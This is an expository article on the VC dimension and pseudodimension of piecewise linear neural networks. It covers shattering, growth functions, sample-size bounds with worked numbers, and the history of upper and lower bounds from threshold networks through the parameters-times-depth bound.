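# VC dimension and pseudodimension of piecewise linear neural networks, and the sample sizes they imply

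## What the VC dimension and the pseudodimension measure

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it around 1970, while studying when sample frequencies are close to the true probabilities for many events at once. In machine learning, it determines, up to constant factors, how many labelled examples are enough to learn a classifier from the class, whatever distribution the examples come from. The pseudodimension, which goes back to work by David Pollard, extends the idea to real-valued functions, such as the raw output of a neural network.

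A neural network with a fixed architecture defines a class of this kind, with one function for each setting of its parameters. For commonly used networks, the VC dimension is close to the number of parameters times the number of layers, times a logarithmic factor.

### A small network, counted

In a feed-forward network, signals run one way, from the inputs through computing units to an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which returns zero for negative x and returns positive x unchanged. It is called piecewise linear because its graph consists of straight pieces, in this case two. The output unit applies no activation and returns its weighted sum. The network becomes a classifier if we label an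 input 1 when the output is positive and 0 otherwise.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) describes the size of a network with three counts. W is the number of trainable parameters (weights and biases), U is the number of computing units, and L is the number of layers, meaning the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Inputs do not count as units or as a layer, and connections may skip layers.

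Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1/2

The two hidden units and the output unit each have two weights and a bias, so W = 9, with U = 3 and L = 2. The hidden biases are zero here, but they count toward W because they are adjustable. With these weights and biases the output is |x₁ − x₂| − 1/2, so the network labels the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the unit square with 1, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) with 0. The class contains every function obtained by some setting of the nine parameters.

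### Shattering and the growth function

A class shatters a set of n points if it can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of them with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest. To prove that V is at least 3, it is enough to find one shattered set of three points, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but to prove that V is below 4, one has to show that the class shatters no set of four.

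The standard example is the class of lines in the plane, where each line labels one side 1 and the other side 0, and either choice of sides is allowed. This class shatters any three points that do not lie on a common line. A line with all three points on the same side gives the two constant labellings, one for each choice of sides. In each of the other six labellings, one point has a different label from the other two, and a line can separate it from them.

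Lines cannot produce every labelling of four points in the plane, wherever the points lie. A line gives a point label 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and label 0 otherwise. For any four points, there are four multipliers, not all zero, that sum to zero and make the weighted sum of the points zero, because these conditions are three linear equations in four unknowns. Suppose a line gave label 1 to the points with positive multipliers and label 0 to the rest. Multiplying w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b at each point by that point's multiplier would then give four terms that are all zero or more, with at least one positive, so their sum would be positive. But the conditions on the multipliers make the sum zero, so no line can produce this labelling. The same argument works for q + 2 points in q dimensions, and flat separators there have VC dimension q + 1.

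The small network above labels the corners of the square in a way that no line can. Flipping the signs in its output unit gives the opposite labelling, which no line can produce either. Lines can produce the other 14 of the 16 labellings, and so can the network, because the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z lets it reproduce any line. The nine-parameter network therefore shatters the four corners, so its VC dimension is at least 4.

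A class with a single parameter can have infinite VC dimension, so V does not simply track the number of parameters. Zhao gives the standard example, the class that labels a number x with 1 when sin(ax) is positive. To give the points 1/10, 1/100, …, 1/10ᵏ any labels y₁, y₂, …, y_k, set a equal to π times the whole number 1 + Σ(1 − yᵢ)10ⁱ. At the point 1/10ʲ, the terms with i > j contribute even multiples of π, which do not change the sine. The term i = j adds π, and so flips the sign, exactly when yⱼ = 0. The remaining terms add a positive amount less than π/8, which does not affect the sign. For the labels 1, 0 this gives a = 101π, and sin(10.1π) is positive while sin(1.01π) is negative. This construction stores the labels in the decimal digits of a single weight, and work on deep networks uses the same trick in binary.

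The VC dimension V gives only the number of points beyond which a class can no longer produce every labelling. The growth function G(n) gives, for each n, the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any n points. It equals 2ⁿ up to n = V. For lines in the plane it is n² − n + 2, which gives 8 for three points and 14 for four. For a hundred points it gives 9,902, out of more than 10³⁰ possible labellings.

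This collapse from exponential to polynomial growth is general. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension V satisfies

G(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, V) ≤ (en/V)^V,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n, e is 2.718…, and the second inequality needs n ≥ V. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, slightly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

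The lemma follows from the stronger claim that any list of N different labellings of n points shatters at least N subsets of those points, counting the empty set. To prove this by induction on n, we split the list according to the label of the last point. By the induction hypothesis, each part shatters at least as many subsets of the other n − 1 points as it has labellings. If only one part shatters a subset S, the full list also shatters S. If both parts do, the full list shatters both S and S together with the last point. The full list therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two parts' counts add up to, which is at least N. Since no shattered subset has more than V points, N is at most the number of subsets with V points or fewer, which is the sum in the lemma.

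### From counting to sample size

A function's training error is the share of the n training examples it mislabels, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. For a single function chosen before seeing the data, the probability that the two errors differ by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. But a learning algorithm chooses its function after seeing the data, and may well choose one whose training error is low by luck. Uniform convergence addresses this problem by requiring training error and true error to be close for every function in the class at once. For a finite class of N functions, the probability that the errors differ by ε or more for at least one function is at most the sum of the N individual bounds, which is at most δ when n ≥ (ln 2N + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

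The sum is useless when there are infinitely many functions, so the argument uses the growth function. Zhao sketches this argument, which also uses a second, imaginary sample of n examples, called the ghost sample.

1. Suppose some function has a training error more than ε away from its true error. With probability at least 1/2 (once nε² ≥ 2), its error on the ghost sample then differs from its training error by more than ε/2. So it is enough to compare two finite samples, at the price of a factor of 2.
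2. Fix the 2n examples and pair them up, one real and one ghost example in each pair. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into which sample. All examples come independently from one distribution, so the coin tosses change no probabilities.
3. Functions that agree on all 2n points are now interchangeable, and at most G(2n) different cases remain. In each of them the coin tosses produce a gap above ε/2 with probability at most 2exp(−nε²/8).

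Altogether the chance that any function in the class is off by more than ε is at most

4 · G(2n) · exp(−nε²/8).

When V is finite, the lemma implies that G(2n) grows no faster than a fixed power of n, so the exponential factor brings the bound to zero as n increases. If the class could shatter sets of every size, G(2n) would be 4ⁿ and the bound would never drop below 1.

The theorem that people usually have in mind when they quote the VC dimension concerns sample complexity. This is the smallest number of examples with which some learning algorithm, for every distribution, comes within ε of the best true error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework for such guarantees has the name PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". There are two cases, which Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*,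 puts side by side. Up to constant factors, the sample complexity is

(V + log(1/δ))/ε if some function in the class is perfect, and

(V + log(1/δ))/ε² in general.

The first case needs fewer examples because the algorithm only has to avoid functions that fit all the data but have a true error above ε, and does not have to estimate error rates to within ε. A given function with a true error above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn).

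The exact rate in the first case stayed open for decades. Any function that fits the training data perfectly works, but the classical bound for it has V·log(1/ε) in place of V. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the logarithm with a majority vote among many classifiers trained on heavily overlapping parts of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, showed that a much simpler vote is enough, among three functions, each fitted to a separate block of the data. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, which is rare because the blocks are independent. Plain fitting does not guarantee the optimal rate, since some perfectly fitting classifiers fall short of it.

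In the general case plain fitting is good enough: choosing the function with the fewest training mistakes, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, already attains the rate. Michel Talagrand proved this upper bound in 1994, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the matching lower bound twenty years before, according to *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016). The picture shifts a little if one also keeps track of τ, the error of the best function in the class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that empirical risk minimisation then loses a factor of √ln(1/τ), as does any other method that must return a function from the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, found a method without this loss. Its error exceeds τ by at most a constant times

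√(τ(V + log(1/δ))/n) + (V + log(1/δ))/n,

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant for every class and distribution. Setting τ = 0 gives back the first rate, and a fixed positive τ the second.

Constants matter when calculating actual sample sizes. Two examples are lines in the plane, with V = 3, and a linear classifier on 999 measurements, with V = 1,000. Both use an error of 5% (ε = 0.05) and a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01).

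| | V = 3 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some function is perfect: no method manages with fewer, for the worst distribution | 88 | 625 |
| Some function is perfect: enough for any function that fits all the data | about 3,100 | about 890,000 |
| No assumption: enough to bring every training error within 0.05 of the true error | about 139,000 | about 39 million |

The first row uses the explicit lower bounds that Hanneke quotes, the larger of (V − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ). The second uses the version of the classical bound in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, a failure probability of at most 2(13/ε)^(2V)·exp(−εn/4), and the third uses the ghost-sample inequality above. For V = 1,000 the first two rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The optimal theorem does not help to close this gap, because the constant that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove for their vote is 10⁷, which here amounts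 to 200 billion examples. Removing the logarithm saves a factor of only about 6. Results of this kind show how the sample size has to grow with V and 1/ε, but they are nearly useless for deciding how much data to collect.

The lower bounds also hold only for the worst distribution. The usual construction behind (V − 1)/(32ε) takes a set of V points that the class shatters, gives one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the others, whose labels are set by coin tosses. With V = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the 999 rare points share 40% of the probability, and the bound is about 625 examples. About 250 of those examples land on rare points, so at least three quarters of the rare points stay unseen on average. Any method is wrong half the time on the unseen points, which gives an expected error of about 15%. Few real data sets look like this, and if the data fell on only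 a dozen inputs, a modest sample would suffice for the same class.

The 1/ε² in the general case has a similar source. Suppose the label of each shattered point is a fresh toss of a coin with a bias of order ε. Finding out which side the coin favours takes about 1/ε² tosses for each of the V points. When the labels contain no randomness, even if no function in the class matches them, the rate depends on how many points two functions in the class can disagree on. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that if any two functions disagree on at most K points, the number of examples needed is again of order 1/ε, up to logarithms, with a factor that grows as K^(1/3) for fixed V and δ. If functions can disagree on arbitrarily many points, as networks with real-valued inputs can, an earlier lower bound of order log(1/δ)/ε²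 still holds.

### Real-valued outputs

Many networks predict a quantity or assign a score, so the value of their output matters and not only its sign. For classes of such networks, the pseudodimension replaces the VC dimension. A class pseudo-shatters n points if there are thresholds, one for each point, such that for every labeling of the points with 0s and 1s, some function in the class exceeds the threshold at exactly the points labeled 1. The pseudodimension is the largest n for which the class pseudo-shatters some set of n points.

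If all thresholds are zero, this is ordinary shattering by the sign of the output. The pseudodimension is therefore never smaller than the VC dimension, and every lower bound on the VC dimension also holds for the pseudodimension. An upper bound on the VC dimension may not hold for the pseudodimension, because the class may shatter more points when thresholds can differ from point to point. The two dimensions differ even for the smallest networks, although Bartlett and colleagues assert that they are equal for a neural network of fixed architecture.

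A network with one input and one hidden ReLU unit has four parameters, and its graph is flat on one side of a kink and a straight slope on the other. The function therefore only rises or only falls, so its sign changes at most once, and the network cannot label three points 0, 1, 0 from left to right. Its VC dimension is 2. For the pseudodimension, consider the points 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds 0, 1 and 2. Constant functions at heights 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 produce the patterns 000, 100, 110 and 111. The network can also realise rising functions with values (0, 0, 3), (0, 2, 3), (0, 1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 3) at the three points, which produce the remaining patterns 001, 011, 010 and 101, so its pseudodimension is at least 3.

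*A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) repairs the argument by treating the threshold as one more input. A function f exceeds the threshold t at the point x exactly when f(x) − t is positive, so the pseudodimension of the original class equals the VC dimension of the functions that label the pair (x, t) by the sign of f(x) − t. To compute these functions, add an input for t to the network and connect it straight to the output unit with weight −1. Letting that weight vary only makes the class bigger. The new network has q + 1 inputs instead of q, W + 1 parameters instead of W, and the same L and U. Any upper bound on the VC dimension in terms of W and L therefore bounds the pseudodimension once W + 1 replaces W, which changes only the constants. *On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (Lu,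 Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same step to the derivatives of networks.

The pseudodimension is useful for sample sizes because it has a counterpart to the Sauer–Shelah lemma. A real-valued class can produce infinitely many patterns of values on n points, so we count patterns only up to a tolerance ε. If all values lie between −B and B and the pseudodimension is P, then for any n ≥ P points there is a list of at most (2enB/(εP))^P value patterns that comes within ε of every function in the class. Lu and colleagues take this form of the result from the textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett. The count again grows as a fixed power of n, so the reasoning about finite lists works much as before. The bound B is essential because, without some limit on the outputs or on how often extreme values occur, a single rare example could dominate the average error.

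### What these numbers leave out

The growth function is a maximum over all sets of n points, so a class's VC dimension can come from a set of inputs that no data source produces. On the inputs that do occur, the class may produce far fewer labellings, and learning may require far less data. Unlike scale-sensitive measures, neither dimension depends on how far a function's values are from its thresholds.

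The guarantee does not depend on the training method either, because uniform convergence covers every function in the class, including ones that no training run would return. But the guarantee is weak for large networks. When n is smaller than V, the class may be able to fit any labels on the training inputs, and the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Counting labellings cannot explain Zhao's observation that networks in practice often have many more parameters than training examples and still predict well on natural data.

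The VC dimension also doesn't measure computation time. In Hanneke's definition, a learning algorithm is any map from data sets to classifiers, with no limit on its running time. Sample complexity is the amount of data that would suffice if one could search through all settings of the weights. That search can be hard even for tiny networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that deciding whether a network of three threshold units, with a growing number of inputs, can fit a given set of labelled examples is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves that problem in polynomial time on every data set, whatever sample size the VC dimension implies.

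## From threshold units to quadratic growth, 1965 to 1998

Early networks used threshold units, which output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs plus the bias is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) counted exactly how many labellings of a set of points a single unit can produce, adding the points one at a time.

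Suppose the unit has W weights, with the bias treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Let K(n, W) be the number of labellings it can produce on n points that have no special alignment. Each of these labellings extends to one further point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating plane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one weight, so K(n, W − 1) labellings extend in both ways, and

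K(n + 1, W) = K(n, W) + K(n, W − 1).

The solution is K(n, W) = 2[C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, W − 1)]. For W = 3 it equals n² − n + 2, the count for lines in the plane.

When n = 2W, the unit can produce half of all labellings, for example 32 of the 64 labellings of six points with three weights. With nine points and the same three weights, it can produce only 74 of 512. As W grows, the drop gets steeper, and for large W the unit can produce nearly all labellings of slightly fewer than 2W points but hardly any of slightly more. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) therefore puts the natural capacity at two patterns per degree of freedom, for planes and for a wider family of curved surfaces. The VC dimension is only W, because it requires the unit to produce every labelling. Both measures are proportional to the number of parameters.

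### Whole networks of threshold units

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extended the counting to networks. Put the units in an order in which each receives signals only from the inputs and from earlier units, and fix n inputs. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a first unit with W₁ parameters can label the n inputs in at most (en/W₁)^W₁ ways. Once we choose one of these labellings, the second unit also receives n fixed inputs, and the lemma limits its labellings in the same way. Continuing to the output unit and multiplying the counts gives at most (Uen/W)^W labellings for the whole network, when n is at least W. This is less than 2ⁿ at n = 2W·log₂(eU), so

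V ≤ 2W·log₂(eU).

With threshold units in place of its ReLUs, the nine-parameter network of the previous section would have a VC dimension of at most 54.

For networks with one hidden layer, Baum and Haussler also gave a lower bound close to W, using a slicing construction. In any labelling of 2jq points in general position in q dimensions, at most jq points carry the rarer label, so we can divide these into j groups of at most q points. A plane passes through each group and misses all other points, and two threshold units can mark out a thin slab around that plane. The output unit then detects whether a point lies in one of the j slabs. A network with 2j hidden units therefore shatters 2jq points, which is nearly its number of parameters for large q and j.

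The two bounds translate into sample sizes. If a network labels all but a fraction ε/2 of (32W/ε)·ln(32U/ε) examples correctly, its true error is almost certainly at most ε. With one hidden layer, any learning method needs on the order of W/ε examples for some distributions. Baum and Haussler dropped the constants and the logarithm and guessed that W/ε examples would be enough in practice, or ten per weight for 90% accuracy. Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and they thought it worked fairly well. Their theorem gives a much weaker guarantee, requiring about 3,300 examples per weight for a network of 100 units and ε = 0.1. They regarded the factor 32 as an overestimate and did not know whether the logarithm was necessary.

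Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, showed that some threshold networks of depth three with W parameters have VC dimension of order W log W. This disproved the conjecture that a network's VC dimension grows at most linearly in W. Many people had guessed this because a single unit has a VC dimension equal to its number of parameters, and it is hard to see how a network could have more capacity than its units combined.

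Maass's construction stores about log₂ n useful bits in each weight. Let n be a power of two, and let each input encode whole numbers p and q between 1 and n, and m between 1 and log₂ n. There are n² log₂ n inputs. For fixed p and q, the desired labels form a word of log₂ n bits, which we can read as a number i between 1 and n. Suppose that, for each q, different values of p have different words. Then for each q and i, one weight can hold the value of p at which the word i occurs. One threshold unit tests whether p is at least this weight, and another tests whether p is at most this weight. Both tests succeed only when i is the word for p and q. A unit in the next layer outputs bit m of that word.

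Arbitrary labels may repeat words, so Maass writes each word as the bitwise exclusive-or of two words taken from lists without repeats. Filling the lists greedily works if there are fewer than n words to avoid at each step. This condition holds for half the values of p, and a second pair of lists covers the other half.

The whole network has about 16n² edges, and its adjustable weights are whole numbers no larger than n. It shatters more points than it has edges only when n is at least 2¹⁷, which requires about 275 billion edges. Maass's theorem settles the order of growth, but the extra capacity in this construction would not show up in a network of ordinary size.

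### Sign patterns of polynomials

Counting unit by unit fails when the units output real numbers, because a ReLU unit can send infinitely many lists of values to the next unit, so there is no finite count to multiply. The solution is to fix the inputs and treat the parameters as variables. As long as no hidden unit switches between its flat and sloping pieces, the output for each input is a polynomial in the parameters. The labelling of n inputs is then the sign pattern of n polynomials, meaning which of them are positive.

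Hugh Warren published a bound on the number of sign patterns in 1968. In the slightly improved form that later work on networks uses, m polynomials of degree at most D in w variables, with m ≥ w, have at most

2(2emD/w)^w

sign patterns.

With two variables, each polynomial is zero along a curve, and the curves cut the plane into regions. No polynomial changes sign inside a region, so there are at most as many patterns as regions. Some patterns may occur only on a curve, where a polynomial is zero, but subtracting a tiny constant from every polynomial moves these patterns into open regions. Jakob Steiner counted the regions formed by lines and planes in 1826, and Ludwig Schläfli later did so in any number of dimensions, as Cover and Efron note. Curves of higher degree can cross more often and make more regions, which is why D appears in the bound.

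Twenty lines cut the plane into at most 211 regions. Twenty ellipses, each crossing every other at four points, cut it into 762. Warren's bound gives about 5,900 for the lines (D = 1) and 23,600 for the ellipses (D = 2). Both bounds are well above the true counts but far below the 1,048,576 conceivable patterns of twenty signs. For three lines the bound is 133, which is uninformative because three signs have only eight patterns. The bound is useful when m is large compared with w, because it grows as m^w while the number of conceivable patterns doubles with each new polynomial.

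Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, turned this into a general theorem. Consider a class with W real parameters in which a logical formula decides the label of a point. If the formula combines s different polynomial equations or inequalities of degree at most D, then

V ≤ 2W·log₂(8eDs).

For the proof, suppose the class shatters v points. Substituting the points into the formula gives vs polynomials in the W parameters, and their signs determine all v labels. A version of Warren's bound that counts zero as a third sign limits the number of patterns to (8eDsv/W)^W. This must be at least 2^v, so

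v ≤ W·log₂(8eDs) + W·log₂(v/W).

If v/W is at most 8eDs, the second term is no larger than the first, and the theorem follows. If v/W is larger than 8eDs, then v is less than 2W·log₂(v/W), so v is less than 4W, which is also within the bound.

The nine-parameter ReLU network fits this description. Two inequalities determine which hidden units are active, and four more determine the sign of the output, one for each combination of active and inactive units. The proof depends only on the degree in the parameters, which is at most 2 for each polynomial. With W = 9, s = 6 and D = 2, the VC dimension is at most 144.

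In a large network the number of combinations is exponential, but the theorem's bound depends only on the logarithms of s and D. Goldberg and Jerrum therefore applied the theorem to any program that computes the label in at most t steps, where a step is an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison of real numbers. Each arithmetic step at most doubles the degree, so D is at most 2^t. Comparisons make the program branch into at most 2^t paths, and the formula needs at most 2^t different inequalities. The theorem then gives a bound of order Wt on the VC dimension. A piecewise linear network needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight and a few comparisons per unit, so t is proportional to W, and the VC dimension is O(W²).

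The allowed steps cannot include the sine, because the one-parameter sine class has infinite VC dimension. The method still works for sine units if the inputs are integers of bounded size, because sin(ax) is then a polynomial in sin a and cos a. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, counted sign patterns for two-layer networks on such inputs and obtained sample sizes proportional to the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

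### A network with W² capacity

The O(W²) bound might have been an artefact of the proof, and Maass listed as an open problem whether a matching lower bound exists. Baum and Haussler had conjectured that bounds like theirs also hold for units with smooth, sigmoid-shaped activations. If so, on the order of W log W examples would have been enough for these networks as well.

In *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* (journal version 1997), Koiran and Sontag showed that this is not the case. Their network combines threshold units with linear units, which simply output their weighted sum. It has n adjustable weights a₁, …, aₙ, each with n binary digits, and its inputs are pairs (x, y) of whole numbers between 1 and n. The network selects the weight a_y and outputs its xth digit. The digits can take any values, so the network can produce every labelling of the n² pairs. Including the weights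 of the units that select and read the digits, the network has 19n − 13 weights. From n = 19 on, it shatters more points than it has weights, and with n = 100 it shatters 10,000 points with 1,887 weights.

The result surprised people because the VC dimension is only of order W for networks of linear units alone and of order W log W for networks of threshold units alone. A threshold unit outputs a single bit, so later units cannot recover the rest of a stored number from it. A linear unit can pass on all the digits but cannot test whether a number exceeds a threshold. When the two alternate, the linear units carry the remaining digits forward while the threshold units extract them one by one. Goldberg and Jerrum had already used a program that extracts digits this way to show that their bound for programs is tight, and Koiran and Sontag built on that idea.

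They also showed that sigmoid-shaped units can serve as both threshold and linear units, because such a unit is close to a threshold when its weights are large and close to linear when they are small. ReLUs can replace both kinds of unit too. The difference max(0, z/ε) − max(0, z/ε − 1) is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ ε, so two ReLUs can replace a threshold on any finite set of inputs if ε is small enough. Two ReLUs can also reproduce a linear unit, since z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). These replacements multiply the number of weights only by a constant.

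W² is therefore the correct order for piecewise linear networks in general. But the construction needs weights with as many binary digits as there are stored weights, and a number of layers proportional to W. Practical networks in the 1990s had only a few layers, regardless of how many weights they had.

### Depth as a separate quantity

Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir (1998), in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, therefore kept the number of layers apart from the number of parameters. For activations made of a fixed number of polynomial pieces of fixed degree, they proved that the VC dimension is

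O(WL log W + WL²).

Their proof applies Warren's bound once per layer. For n fixed inputs, the sums entering the first layer are linear functions of the parameters. Their signs, relative to the points where the activation changes pieces, divide parameter space into regions. Inside one region, every first-layer unit stays on one piece for each input, so the sums entering the second layer are fixed polynomials, and their signs divide the region further. At the output, the number of labellings is at most a product of L Warren bounds, each with an exponent of at most W. The logarithm of this product gives the term WL log W. The other term, WL², comes from the degree of the polynomials, which the proof allows to double with each layer in the piecewise linear case, so its logarithm is up to L in each of the L factors.

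When L is fixed, the bound is O(W log W), as for threshold networks, and constructions by Maass and others attain this order. Adding parameters without adding layers therefore cannot produce quadratic growth. The bound is still used for activations with curved pieces. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* to show that the number of coefficients a network built from spline functions needs to approximate every function of a given smoothness grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

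For the lower bound, Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir again stored labels in binary digits, but chose the number of digits M separately from the number of stored weights N. The network extracts one digit per step, starting with c₁ equal to the selected weight. At each step it outputs the digit 1 if c is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, then doubles c and subtracts the digit. For the weight 0.1011 in binary, which is 11/16, the steps are as follows.

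| Step | c in binary | c in decimal | Digit | Next c = 2c − digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1011 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling c shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and subtracting the digit that crosses the binary point removes it. A threshold unit compares c with 1/2, and a linear unit then computes the next c, so each step takes two layers.

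The first part of an input selects a stored weight, and the second selects which of its digits to return. The second part has M entries, all 0 except for a 1 at the wanted position. For each position, a threshold unit outputs 1 only if the extracted digit and the corresponding entry are both 1. At most one of these units outputs 1, and it does so exactly when the wanted digit is 1. The sixteen possible four-digit weights therefore give the sixteen labellings of four inputs.

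All N stored weights share the same extraction layers, so the network shatters NM points with only N + 10M − 7 parameters in 2M layers. For example, with M = 4 digits and N = 100 stored weights, it shatters 400 points with 133 parameters and eight layers. Setting M to about L/2 and using at least half of the parameters as stored weights gives a VC dimension of at least ⌊L/2⌋·⌊W/2⌋, where the brackets round down, whenever W ≥ 10L − 14. This bound is of order WL. It also holds for piecewise linear networks, because units that rise linearly from 0 to 1 and are flat elsewhere can replace both the threshold and the linear units.

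### The gap in 1998

The largest possible VC dimension of a piecewise linear network was now known to be of order W log W for a fixed number of layers and W² for a number of layers proportional to W. At depths in between, the lower bound was of order WL and the upper bound of order WL², or W² where that is smaller. Ignoring logarithms, the gap was widest when L was about √W. With a million parameters and a thousand layers, for example, the lower bound is of order 10⁹ and the upper bound of order 10¹². Constants add to the uncertainty at moderate depth. For a million parameters, ten layers and 3,000 of the units just described, the explicit upper bound is about 965 million. The lower bound shows only that some network with that many parameters and layers has a VC dimension of at least 2.5 million.

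In the same conference volume, Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* announced a lower bound with an additional logarithm, of order WL log(U/L) for a fixed number of pieces of fixed degree. Sakurai only outlined the proof, which starts from a construction with squaring units, and ReLU networks cannot compute squares exactly. In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues listed WL and W log W as the best earlier lower bounds. They narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for piecewise linear networks to at most a logarithmic factor by counting the degree in each layer more carefully and extracting digits in blocks. For activations with curved pieces, the upper bound still contains the WL² term from 1998.

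## The upper bound: parameters times depth

Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, announced that the VC dimension of a piecewise linear network is O(WL log W). The full version, written with Peter Bartlett, contains the proofs and a sharper bound that depends on where the parameters are in the network. The proof closely follows the one Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir gave in 1998. The main change is that the degree of the polynomials grows by one per layer instead of doubling.

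### Cutting up the weight space

A network with two adjustable parameters, a and b, shows the idea. Its output is b·max(0, x − a) − 1, and it is evaluated at the two inputs x = 1 and x = 2. Each parameter setting is a point (a, b) in the plane. The hidden unit switches between its flat and sloping pieces at a = 1 for the first input and at a = 2 for the second, so two vertical lines cut the plane into three strips.

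| Strip | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 2 | Labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < 1 | b(1 − a) − 1 | b(2 − a) − 1 | 00, 01, 11 |
| 1 ≤ a < 2 | −1 | b(2 − a) − 1 | 00, 01 |
| a ≥ 2 | −1 | −1 | 00 |

Inside a strip, both outputs are fixed polynomials in a and b, of degree at most 2. The curves where they equal zero divide the strips into six regions in total, and each region has a single labelling, so the network produces at most six labellings. This bound rules nothing out for two inputs, which have only four possible labellings, but for ten inputs the same count gives 66 regions, so the network produces at most 66 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

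The general proof works one layer at a time. Fix n inputs and a ReLU network with L layers. Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ the total number of parameters in layers 1 to i, so that W_L = W.

1. For each input, each first-layer unit receives a weighted sum that is linear in its parameters. This makes nk₁ polynomials of degree 1 in W₁ variables. By Warren's bound they have at most 2(2enk₁/W₁)^W₁ sign patterns, and we cut the weight space into one region for each pattern. Inside a region, we know for every input which first-layer units output zero and which pass on their sum unchanged.
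2. Inside one of these regions, a sum entering the second layer consists of second-layer weights multiplied by first-layer sums, plus a bias. It is a polynomial of degree 2 in W₂ variables. There are nk₂ such polynomials, and their signs cut the region into at most 2(2en·2k₂/W₂)^W₂ smaller ones.
3. Each further layer multiplies the earlier sums by one new weight, so the degree rises by one. The sums entering layer i have degree at most i, and their signs cut each existing region into at most 2(2en·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ pieces.
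4. At the end, the output for each input is a polynomial of degree at most L inside each region, and its sign is the label. Warren's bound, with i = L and a single unit, limits the number of labellings per region.

Multiplying the counts for all layers gives

G(n) ≤ 2(2en·k₁/W₁)^W₁ · 2(2en·2k₂/W₂)^W₂ · … · 2(2en·L·k_L/W_L)^W_L.

The argument still works when connections skip layers, because they add terms of lower degree. Warren's bound requires at least as many polynomials as variables, which holds whenever n is at least W₁ + … + W_L.

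Because the degree is inside the parentheses, a degree of i contributes only log i. This is absorbed into the existing logarithm, so the WL² term of the 1998 bound does not appear.

The same cutting works for other networks if the signs of polynomials in the parameters determine every switch. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extended it to a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

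### Solving for the largest shattered set

The product is awkward to work with, so Bartlett and colleagues replace it with a single power. Write

S = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L and R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L.

By the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, the product is at most 2^L·(2enR/S)^S. Now suppose that the network shatters V points, where V is at least S (if V is smaller, the bound below holds anyway). Then G(V) = 2^V, and taking logarithms gives

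V ≤ L + S·log₂(2eR) + S·log₂(V/S).

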